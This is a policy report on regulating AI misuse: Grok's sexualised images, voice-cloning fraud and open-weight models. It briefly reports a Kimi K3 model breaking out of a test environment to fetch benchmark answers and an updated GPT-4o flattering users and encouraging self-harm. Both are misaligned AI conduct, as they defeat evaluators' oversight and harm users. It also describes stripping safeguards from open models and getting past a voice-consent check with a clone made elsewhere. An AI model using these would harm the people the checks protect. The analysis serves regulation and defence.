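| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | People in sexual positions or revealing clothing, including swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65%, or 3 million in 11 days |
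| Oh | One day's images in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |

The shares differ mainly because the definitions do. None of the counts measures consent, so all of them include bikini pictures that people requested of themselves. The most quoted figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an extrapolation from 101 such images in the Center's sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives 23,000 as a minimum for child sexual abuse material, which is more than the sample supports.

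Even the lowest count of Grok's images is very large for this field. By Conger and colleagues' count, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. MrDeepFakes, a site that has since closed, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

### What the authorities did and what X changed

The French government was among the first to react, calling the images "clearly illegal" on 2 January, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) reported. On 5 January Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, asked X to explain. On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply.

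Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that people could no longer use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Indonesia and Malaysia announced that they were blocking Grok entirely, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

More authorities acted after the second curb. On 16 January, California's attorney general sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop at once (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The EU opened its case on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On 3 February, Britain's privacy regulator began its own investigation and French police searched X's Paris offices. By then,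 37 American state attorneys general had taken some action (Biometric Update, *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*).

X introduced both curbs before any authority had found that it had broken a law. Official pressure may have caused them, since the first came three days after Ofcom first contacted X and the second came two days after Ofcom opened a formal investigation, but X chose the terms itself. Lefkowitz, whose audit of 43 incidents Fontana and colleagues cite, argues that the first curb merely turned the abuse into a paid feature.

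### What still worked afterwards

In the week after the second curb, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Grok's separate app and website had no such restriction, and people could still make sexual images there in private.

Nine reporters then tested Grok with dozens of prompts for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). It sometimes produced sexualized images even after they told it that the person in the photo did not consent or would be humiliated. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* adds that Grok's public account was no longer posting such images in large numbers.

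Fontana and colleagues measured what was left on that account. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and found 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still open. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3 per cent of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

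The researchers have no figures from before the curbs, so they cannot say whether the rate fell. Other counts suggest that it fell sharply. In late December at least a quarter of the posts that mentioned Grok asked for an image, and over half of the images Grok made showed someone in minimal attire. By March Grok was making images in only 2.5 per cent of conversations, and 3 per cent of those met the stricter test. "Minimal attire" includes harmless beach scenes, and the December count of posts measured requests rather than images, but these differences are very unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some of the drop may have come from a passing craze rather than the curbs.

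Only 5 per cent of the confirmed conversations involved swimwear, the one garment X had named in its announcement, while 42 per cent involved removing clothes or showing more skin. Many users made small changes over several requests, such as a lower neckline and then a new pose. A filter that judges each request separately will miss much of this, so Fontana and colleagues want checks that cover the whole conversation and the finished picture. The forbidden use is therefore somewhat harder to tell apart from permitted use than the "mostly" in the table of predictions implied, although X has everything it needs to distinguish them.

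X could also have closed accounts. The 1,526 conversations came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the conversations. Under X's rule, these users should have been paying customers, whose payment details the company held. Authorities trying to trace the users of an undressing site have no comparable records.

### A gap in the law

Ofcom could not investigate illegal images that people made in the standalone Grok app, even though the app uses the same company's technology and the images can be just as harmful. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act, the British law on which its case rests, covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. A picture that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic, in which case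 the main duty is to keep children from seeing it.

Britain covered part of the gap by making users liable even if the provider is not. Since 6 February it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

This case scored "yes" for reach because xAI is an identifiable company with assets and offices. The score was correct on geography, but a regulator also needs a law that covers the product.

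### The cases in late 2026

Eleven months after the images spread, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had decided its case. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, reported no provisional finding against X. Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content, partly because X had fixed a fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block it, though Ofcom describes the bar for a block as high.

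The Commission is investigating, under the Digital Services Act, how X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok. The Act leaves the first assessment to the company. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found no mention of Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it, and wants the Commission to say so. The American government is pressing the Commission to enforce the Act less strictly.

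Private claimants and American states have also gone to court. Victims filed a class action in California on 23 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). In July the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI over sexual deepfakes of her that users had made with Grok. She relies on privacy and data protection law and wants the court to order permanent technical safeguards, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). Her claim concerns how the model behaves wherever people use it, so it could cover the app, which Ofcom cannot regulate.

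On 23 November Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, replied that it had promptly tightened its protections and that it acts against accounts that try to bypass them. It also said the individuals responsible should be prosecuted.

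### One large provider against many small ones

X acted much faster than the operators of small sites. It made two changes within 12 days of the French complaint, while San Francisco's lawsuit took 18 months to get 11 of 16 undressing sites offline in California. Dealing with X also took the authorities less work, at least at first. Nobody had to trace an anonymous operator or serve papers in Serbia, and Ofcom began by requesting an explanation.

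The speed is less impressive given the damage. X took a week to make its first change, and at 200,000 images a day, that is about 1.4 million images, more than a small site may ever produce. X had also built the feature itself, so it could have tested it before release. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The result was also incomplete. All images made with Grok pass through the company, so the first factor in the formula for reduction in use is 1. Suppose the curbs stopped 90 per cent of sexual requests to the public account, which is a guess. Use would fall by 90 per cent if nobody went elsewhere, but by 45 per cent if half of the blocked requests moved to other tools. The nearest substitute was Grok's own app, from the same company. Other users may have moved to undressing sites. Traffic to those sites appears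 to have grown, but this is weak evidence of displacement because Grok may also have introduced people to the idea.

Moving an image from a public thread to a private chat still helps the victim somewhat. She no longer finds it under her own post, and strangers no longer join in, although whoever made it can publish it later.

#### Why Grok is an imperfect test

Most undressing sites never get the attention that Grok got, so a less publicised case against a company equally within regulators' reach might go more slowly. Musk started the trend himself, newspapers and researchers counted the images within days, and several governments reacted in the same fortnight. X also earns part of its revenue from advertising, and companies do not want their adverts shown next to sexualised images of schoolgirls. Fear of losing advertisers may have influenced X as much as Ofcom did. However, X's head of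 product announced on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, so the company also had a reason to delay acting.

The firm's attitude to regulators has the opposite effect. X has attributed earlier investigations to politics or hostility to free speech, and Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. X refused Fontana's team the data access that researchers can request under EU law, so the team collected conversations through ten accounts of its own, probably against X's rules. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research. The filters at OpenAI and Google suggest that a more cooperative provider would probably have done better.

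X has cooperated with Ofcom on some other content, though. In May 2026 it promised to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent within 48 hours, according to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that X had met the agreed targets by October, although Ofcom was still worried about how well it removed such content. No comparable targets exist for Grok's images. A reluctant company may be easier to hold to a numerical target that it must report on every quarter than to "proportionate measures", whose meaning it can dispute for a year.

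### Removal within 48 hours

The Grok episode helped bring about the EU ban on undressing systems, which is meant to prevent the pictures from being made. American and British lawmakers have also set a deadline for taking them down. Both measures depend on a platform that the authorities can reach.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or computer-generated. It also gave platforms that mainly carry users' content a year to set up a way to report such images. Since May 2026, these platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim or the victim's representative, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that fail to do so.

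Britain's Online Safety Act already required platforms to remove illegal images swiftly once they knew about them, and a newer rule now sets a limit of 48 hours. On 9 September 2026, Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The deadlines are too recent to have much of a record, but an earlier audit tested removal on X. In this 2024 audit, described by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and others reported some images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as copyright infringements. All the images reported as nudity stayed up for the three weeks of the test, while those reported as copyright infringements came down quickly. X evidently had the staff and software to remove images, so the difference seems to have been legal risk. American copyright law can make a platform pay damages if it ignores a valid notice.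 A 48-hour rule with penalties might give nudity reports the same weight, which is the best reason to expect the rule to work on large platforms.

Regulation probably does much less on forums that specialise in sexual deepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three of these forums from November 2024 to September 2025. Midway through that period, the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and the website MrDeepFakes closed within a week. They estimated what would have happened without these events from activity in each forum's other pornographic sections, which neither event should have affected. Sexual deepfake activity rose above that estimate on all three forums and stayed there, and they found no sign that the forums were taking anything down.

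The study's data end before platforms had to remove anything, so it tests the effects of announcing a law and closing one site. These two events came too close together to separate their effects. On one forum the rise began before either event, which suggests that general growth explains some of it. But users were aware of the law. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) quotes a 4chan user who in August 2025 had worked out which fakes British law did not yet cover and concluded that people there were "safe for now".

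### What removal leaves in place

A removal rule depends on someone finding the image, and victims may never see it. Between 26 and 30 September 2026, Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photos of women. They used Google's search tools and did not download any images. The search turned up four men and 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

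Most of the 46 members counted in that share were not shown to be depicted in manipulated images. Eight, or roughly 3 per cent of the women, appeared in live manipulated images. The other findings were pages and search results connected with a member's name. Many members appear in more than one row below.

| What the search found | Members | Would a 48-hour rule remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images still online | 8 | Yes, if the victim finds them and the site obeys |
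| Her biography or portrait beside a link to an undressing tool | 22 | No, there is no fake image to report yet |
| An active page under her name, raw material or a forum request | 11 | Mostly not |
| A search result whose content has gone or may never have existed | 37 | No, the search result remains |
| A search result for a site that has lost its domain, for example to a seizure | 26 | No, the search result remains |

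The second row is the most troubling for a removal rule. These pages offer a named politician's photo and a link to a tool that can undress the person in it, so each visitor can make a new picture that nobody else will see. The EU ban may reach the tool, but a deadline for deleting pictures does nothing about these.

The audit could have missed images as well, because it covered only what Google had indexed. One of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, for example, keeps its deepfake section behind a login. The audit could also overstate the problem, since some sites use politicians' names just to attract searches and may never have hosted any images.

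A single company that regulators can reach could at least fix the search results. Police seized the domain of CFAKE, a site that published fake nudes, in June 2026, and nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for ten members. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a domain as soon as the authorities seize it. Under the EU's data protection law, a victim now has to request the removal of each address separately.

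## Voice cloning

Rules on fake images can target the image, which stays online until somebody removes it, but a phone call in a cloned voice is over in minutes and leaves nothing to report or take down unless the victim recorded it. Voice cloning also has many innocent uses, such as restoring speech to people who have lost it or translating speech in the speaker's own voice. The prediction was that regulation could hardly control voice cloning, mainly because free models are good enough and the police seldom find the caller.

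### How a system copies a voice

Older speech software needed hours of recordings to imitate one person. Developers now train a model once on speech from many people, so that it learns how voices differ. The model can then imitate a new person from a few seconds of their speech, without further training.

VibeVoice, a speech model that Microsoft published in August 2025, clones a voice from a sample in three steps. Software first compresses the sample into a sequence of units, 7.5 for each second of sound, which capture what the speaker says and how it sounds. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, then takes those units and a new script and predicts the units that would follow if the speaker read the script aloud. Finally, another component refines random noise into detailed sound that fits each unit, much as image models make pictures. A ten-second sample takes up 75 units,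 and 90 minutes of speech, the most the model can make at once, takes up about 40,500.

The smaller cloning version of VibeVoice runs on Colab, a Google service that provides graphics chips through a web browser, so users don't need to own one. The larger version needs more memory, but a high-end gaming card probably has enough.

People can choose from many voice-cloning tools. In 2023 the start-up Coqui published XTTS, which clones a voice from a six-second clip. The company shut down soon afterwards, but people can still download the model. Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning online, published a free model called Chatterbox in 2025. Its code adds an inaudible watermark to every recording, but someone running the code on their own computer can delete that step.

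### A model that its developer withdrew

Microsoft published VibeVoice on 25 August 2025. On 5 September it announced that it had removed the code after finding people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). Microsoft did not describe the misuse.

Volunteers had made a backup the day before that announcement, when the original page and models disappeared. Their group, vibevoice-community (2025), maintains the copy to keep the software available, which Microsoft's licence allows. They have since added code for adapting the model to a new voice, so the copy can do more than the original in this respect. The larger version was still available on Hugging Face in August 2026, on a VibeVoice page with instructions for cloning a voice from a sample. Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the smaller version in May 2026.

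In December 2025 Microsoft released a small version of its next speech model that works only with voices prepared in advance. According to the volunteers' notes, the cloning function had been removed. This is a sensible precaution that a regulator could require developers to take before a release, but it affects only the new model. Anyone who wants to clone a voice can use the August model.

### What the companies ask of their customers

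Most people who want a cloned voice will probably use a website instead of running a model themselves. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which concludes that four of the six services assessed fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing audio.

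| Product | Proof of consent | What happened | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | The investigators made a clone | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The same | The investigators made a clone | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live instead of uploading a file | The investigators played a recording from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Hard to fake, except with a clone made elsewhere | Free |

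The prices and the details of the last two checks come from NBC Miami, which called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective", but IT Brew (2025) reported that it was easy to bypass too. Claburn reported in The Register that four of the services, including Descript, asked for only a name and an email address to open an account. ElevenLabs and Resemble AI at least charge money, which usually leaves a payment record that police can follow.

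Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the sample was small and that some companies did not reply. The companies may also have changed their checks since. But a ticked box, like the pop-up warnings on undressing sites, does not prove that the person affected has consented.

Descript's approach is more promising because a voice recording, unlike a photo, can include a statement of consent. Software can then compare the voice in the statement with the sample. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a stricter version, in which the speaker reads a newly written sentence directly into the microphone, so that nobody can submit an old recording. It acknowledges that someone could still generate the sentence with another speech system.

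This means that people can use a tool with a weak check to bypass a strong one. Someone can get past Descript's check by making a clone on a site that only asks them to tick a box, then having the clone read Descript's consent statement. Requiring a spoken check from every company would close that route, but not the one through VibeVoice or XTTS. It would mostly stop people acting on impulse, such as a pupil who wants to embarrass a teacher, and would delay a professional fraudster by only an afternoon.

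### Can anyone tell?

If people or machines could reliably recognise cloned voices, the ease of making them would matter less. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) tested whether people can. They used recordings of 220 Americans and cloned each voice with ElevenLabs from two short clips.

One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, and for 83 per cent of pairs made up of a real clip and a clone of the same voice. The figure was 11 per cent for real clips of two different people with similar voices, so the listeners weren't simply answering "same" every time.

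A second group of 300 heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones and 67 per cent of the real voices, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would therefore be fooled by about four clones in ten and hang up on a third of genuine callers.

A cloned voice could be easier or harder to detect in a real call than in the test. The test clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones. The listeners had also never met the speakers, whereas a mother might notice something odd about her son's voice. But she has had no warning that the voice may be fake, and she has just heard that her son is in jail.

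Newer research also suggests that people cannot reliably detect cloned voices. *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, from Queen Mary University of London, reports that listeners found clones just as realistic as human recordings. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, found that people classify voices significantly better than chance. The two results are compatible because people can do better than chance and still be wrong too often to rely on.

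#### Software

Detection software tends to do well on the cloning systems it was trained on and much worse on others. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had circulated online in 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, leading free audio detectors scored 48 per cent lower than on older tests, a drop that would bring a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. Fakes are harder to detect in phone audio because a traditional phone line carries only a narrow band of frequencies and loses much of the detail in a voice.

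Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms if it screened every call. Suppose it recognises 95 of every 100 cloned voices and wrongly flags 1 of every 100 real ones, and that 1 call in 10,000 uses a clone. In a million calls, it would flag 95 of the 100 clones and about 10,000 genuine calls, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be correct. The same detector would be more useful to a bank that checks only callers who ask to move large sums. If 1 in 100 of those callers used a clone, about half the alerts would be correct. Screening every call would also require software to listen to everyone's conversations, which Barrington and colleagues mention as a privacy problem.

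#### The phone network

Phone companies can check where a call comes from without listening to it. In the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature with one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The middle grade means it knows only the customer, and the lowest means it knows only where the call entered its network. Companies that later carry the call can use the grade to block it or warn the recipient.

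The signature certifies only the phone number, not the voice, so a fraudster who calls from a number he has properly rented can get the top grade. The system also depends on the signing company being honest and careful, which was its weak point in New Hampshire.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters answered the phone and heard what sounded like President Biden telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, obtained his emails, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes the scheme almost hour by hour.

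Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, a magician, at 8.57 on the Saturday morning. The magician made the recording with ElevenLabs and emailed back two versions at 10.13, for $150. Kramer then chose a caller ID, using a number he found in public election filings. It belonged to the family of a former state Democratic chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name. Kramer told Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of numbers, to display that number. By 7.12 on Sunday evening the company had placed 9,581 calls.

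Investigators found Kramer without analysing the voice. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the company through which many of them had entered the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a firm under the same ownership, and that firm's client, Kramer. Life's answers are dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. Investigators could trace the calls this way because each company had a record of a paying customer. Lingo stopped serving Life once it learned of the investigation, according to Georgetown University's Free Speech Project.

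On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which already required callers to get consent before playing an artificial or prerecorded voice to people at home. The ruling made little difference in this case because the Biden message was prerecorded. It matters more for AI systems that hold a live conversation, whose operators might have argued that the law did not cover them.

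The proceedings ended very differently for the people and companies involved.

| Who | Proceeding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lingo Telecom | FCC | Settled for $1 million in August 2024 |
| Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation | Civil suit by the League of Women Voters and three voters | Consent judgment in May 2025 |
| Kramer | FCC | Fined $6 million in September 2024; refuses to pay |
| Kramer | Criminal trial in New Hampshire | Acquitted of all 22 charges in June 2025 |
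| Kramer | The same civil suit | Ordered to pay $22,500 in November 2025; refuses to pay |

#### The phone company

Lingo had carried nearly 4,000 of the calls, according to In Compliance Magazine, and had given them the top grade without checking that the caller was entitled to the number. The FCC first proposed a fine of $2 million. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement also requires Lingo to confirm each customer's identity and line of business from independent records. Seven months after the calls, the FCC had secured a payment from Lingo and new duties that apply to every call the company carries.

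#### The organiser

The FCC fined Kramer for using a false caller ID number, not for using a cloned voice. The law it applied forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the caller says. The fine was about $626 per call. Kramer never contested it, but he has told reporters that he won't pay.

Kramer may never have to pay the fine. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's power to impose fines because they do not bind anyone until the Justice Department sues and wins before a jury. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the fine earns no interest in the meantime and that the department has five years from the order to sue. In Kramer's case, that deadline is the end of September 2029. He could wait, and if the department does sue, it will have to prove the case from the beginning.

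The criminal trial shows how poorly old laws can fit voice cloning. Kramer admitted organising the calls, but his lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had not approved the primary, making it only a "meaningless straw poll". They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never mentioned Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary. Ramer reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that the jury acquitted Kramer, who could have faced decades in prison.

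An acquittal does not block a civil claim, which needs less proof. In the voters' suit, the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under federal and state law and set damages at $2,500 for each of the three voters, tripled because he had acted knowingly. After Kramer failed to appear in court, the judge issued an order on 21 November 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) that also bans him from repeating the violations anywhere in the country. In AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, Kramer calls the suit a publicity stunt.

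This was about as easy a case as the authorities will get, because the organiser lived in the United States, used American companies, kept his emails and confessed. By late 2025 he had still paid nothing, and the clearest change in behaviour was the phone company's.

### Fraud calls to families and firms

Few fraudsters leave such a trail. In a typical "grandparent scam", a caller claims that a relative has been arrested or injured and needs money at once. The caller is often in another country and rings one person rather than ten thousand. No client list leads back to him, and by the time the family reaches the relative, the money may have passed through several accounts.

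Similar scams target companies. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary after a call he believed was from his boss at the German parent company. The money was then moved to Mexico. The firm's insurer thought the caller had used voice-cloning software, but he was never caught, so the evidence for cloning is the victim's memory of the voice.

The same uncertainty affects the official figures. The FBI separated out AI for the first time in its report on online crime in 2025. PPC Land reported that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI, with losses of $893 million, out of about a million complaints and $20.877 billion in losses overall. AI figured in about 4 per cent of reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

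These reports give no separate figure for cloned voices. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists voice clones alongside fake profiles, forged documents and videos. If investment scams rely mostly on those other methods, as seems likely, cloning accounts for some part of the remaining $261 million in AI-related losses, or at most about 1.3 per cent of all reported losses. This is a rough guess, because some investment scams surely use a celebrity's cloned voice. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) also treats the $893 million total for AI-related losses as a minimum, since many victims never learn that AI was involved. A few victims, however, may blame AI for what was only a good impression or a poor phone connection.

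The figure of nearly $3 billion that often appears in this debate is what Americans lost to all "imposter scams" in 2023, according to Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025). People were pretending to be relatives and tax officials long before anyone could clone a voice, so a rule that abolished voice cloning would probably leave most of that fraud in place.

### Laws that protect a voice

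Several lawmakers have instead treated cloning as a question of who owns a voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, extends the state's existing protection of names and photographs to a person's voice, including simulations of it. A singer whose voice appears in someone else's song can sue. The Act also makes it unlawful to distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

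The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. It would let people license digital copies of their voice and appearance, and require platforms to remove unauthorised copies when notified.

These laws suit the music industry. Someone who releases a fake song wants listeners, so the song stays online on a platform, and the record label has lawyers to pursue it. The laws do little about scam calls, which victims seldom record and which are made by people already committing a crime. The rules about tools are also narrow, because they cover only tools whose primary purpose is producing a particular person's voice. That fits someone who publishes a model trained to sing like one star, but it hardly describes ElevenLabs or VibeVoice, which can copy any voice.

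Consumer Reports wants a broader duty, and has asked the Federal Trade Commission to finalise a rule against impersonating individuals and to hold companies accountable when they "knowingly facilitate fraud". A company that asks customers only to tick a box and give an email address knows very little about them, and the word "knowingly" might reward it for not finding out more. A duty to check consent, whatever the company knows, would avoid that.

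### The tool, the phone company or the bank

A rule for cloning companies can make cloning a voice take a bit of effort instead of a tick in a box, but nearly all determined users would probably switch to the free substitutes already on people's computers. The rule would still be worth having if honest users only had to spend a minute reading a sentence aloud. Narrators and patients who can still speak could do that, but people who have already lost their speech and want to rebuild it from old recordings would need another way to prove who they are.

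Regulators can act against mass calling better through phone companies. Anyone who wants to reach ten thousand voters in an evening needs a company to place the calls, and that company needs others to carry them. Lingo's new duties to know its customers would apply equally to a robocall in Kramer's own voice. This approach works less well for small numbers of calls, since a single call to a grandmother looks like any other. It also works less well for calls from abroad, because the American company that receives them often can't tell who made them. Calls through messaging apps bypass the phone companies' checks.

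Banks are the better place to stop voice-cloning fraud, because nearly every such scheme needs the victim to send money. A bank can act without deciding whether a voice was real. If it sees that an 80-year-old customer who has never made a large transfer is sending her savings to an account opened last week, it can hold the payment while she calls her grandson to check. It could also use voice detectors on the few calls that ask for large transfers, where they work best.

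Banks have had limited reason to do this while the customer bears the loss. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look harder at who opens accounts. But the rule excludes payments abroad, where much of the money is going, and fraudsters can ask for cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency instead. Those substitutes are slower or more suspicious than a bank transfer, so displacement should be much lower than it is for cloning tools, but no one has measured it for calls with cloned voices.

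The prediction of "hardly controllable" therefore seems right for voice cloning itself, but it was too pessimistic about the robocall, where authorities found the organiser within weeks. The detectability score should have distinguished callers who need a company's help to reach a crowd from those who need only a phone. Banks and phone companies cannot do anything about a cloned voice that someone posts online to ruin a colleague's reputation. That case is much closer to the fake images on X, and the platform would have to deal with it.

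## Open-weight language models

VibeVoice remained available after its developer withdrew it because a few volunteers had saved a copy. Large language models can write software, explain laboratory methods and, increasingly, break into computer networks, and anyone can download some of the best ones. Models that anyone can download were predicted to be "hardly controllable after release". Before release, the weights are on one company's servers, where they are much easier to regulate.

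### Once the weights are out

A company that keeps its model closed can withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that people later downloaded over 3 million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have released a better one, but the faulty copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

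Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had broken out of a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot had apparently published the weights by then, so it could only try to do better with its next model.

People who have a copy of an open-weight model can use it unseen and remove the safeguards that the developer trained into it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open language models that people have altered to remove safeguards.

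Kimi K3's weights came with a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence restrains companies that Moonshot could find and sue, but not most fraudsters. Websites that host models can delete the worst altered versions, and casual users may then stop looking for them. But this doesn't remove private copies, and K3's weights, which Forkast reports are 1.4 terabytes, fit on an ordinary external hard drive.

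### How far open models trail closed ones

A new open model makes control harder only if it can do something the public could not already do. The usual measure is how many months open models lag behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November 2026. The lag grows until somebody publishes a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

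Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Early open models were much further behind. SemiAnalysis calculates that Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, scored about half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a combination of four tests, and that no open model closed that gap until July 2024.

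For hacking, the lag seems to be somewhat longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The better one, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai, did as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on hacking and one from December 2025 overall.

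Since then, the hacking ability of models that anyone can download has risen sharply. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI thinks this lag has stayed roughly the same, and treats it as a warning period for defenders.

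All these figures compare open models with closed ones that customers can use. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier than the figures suggest.

### Too big for a home computer

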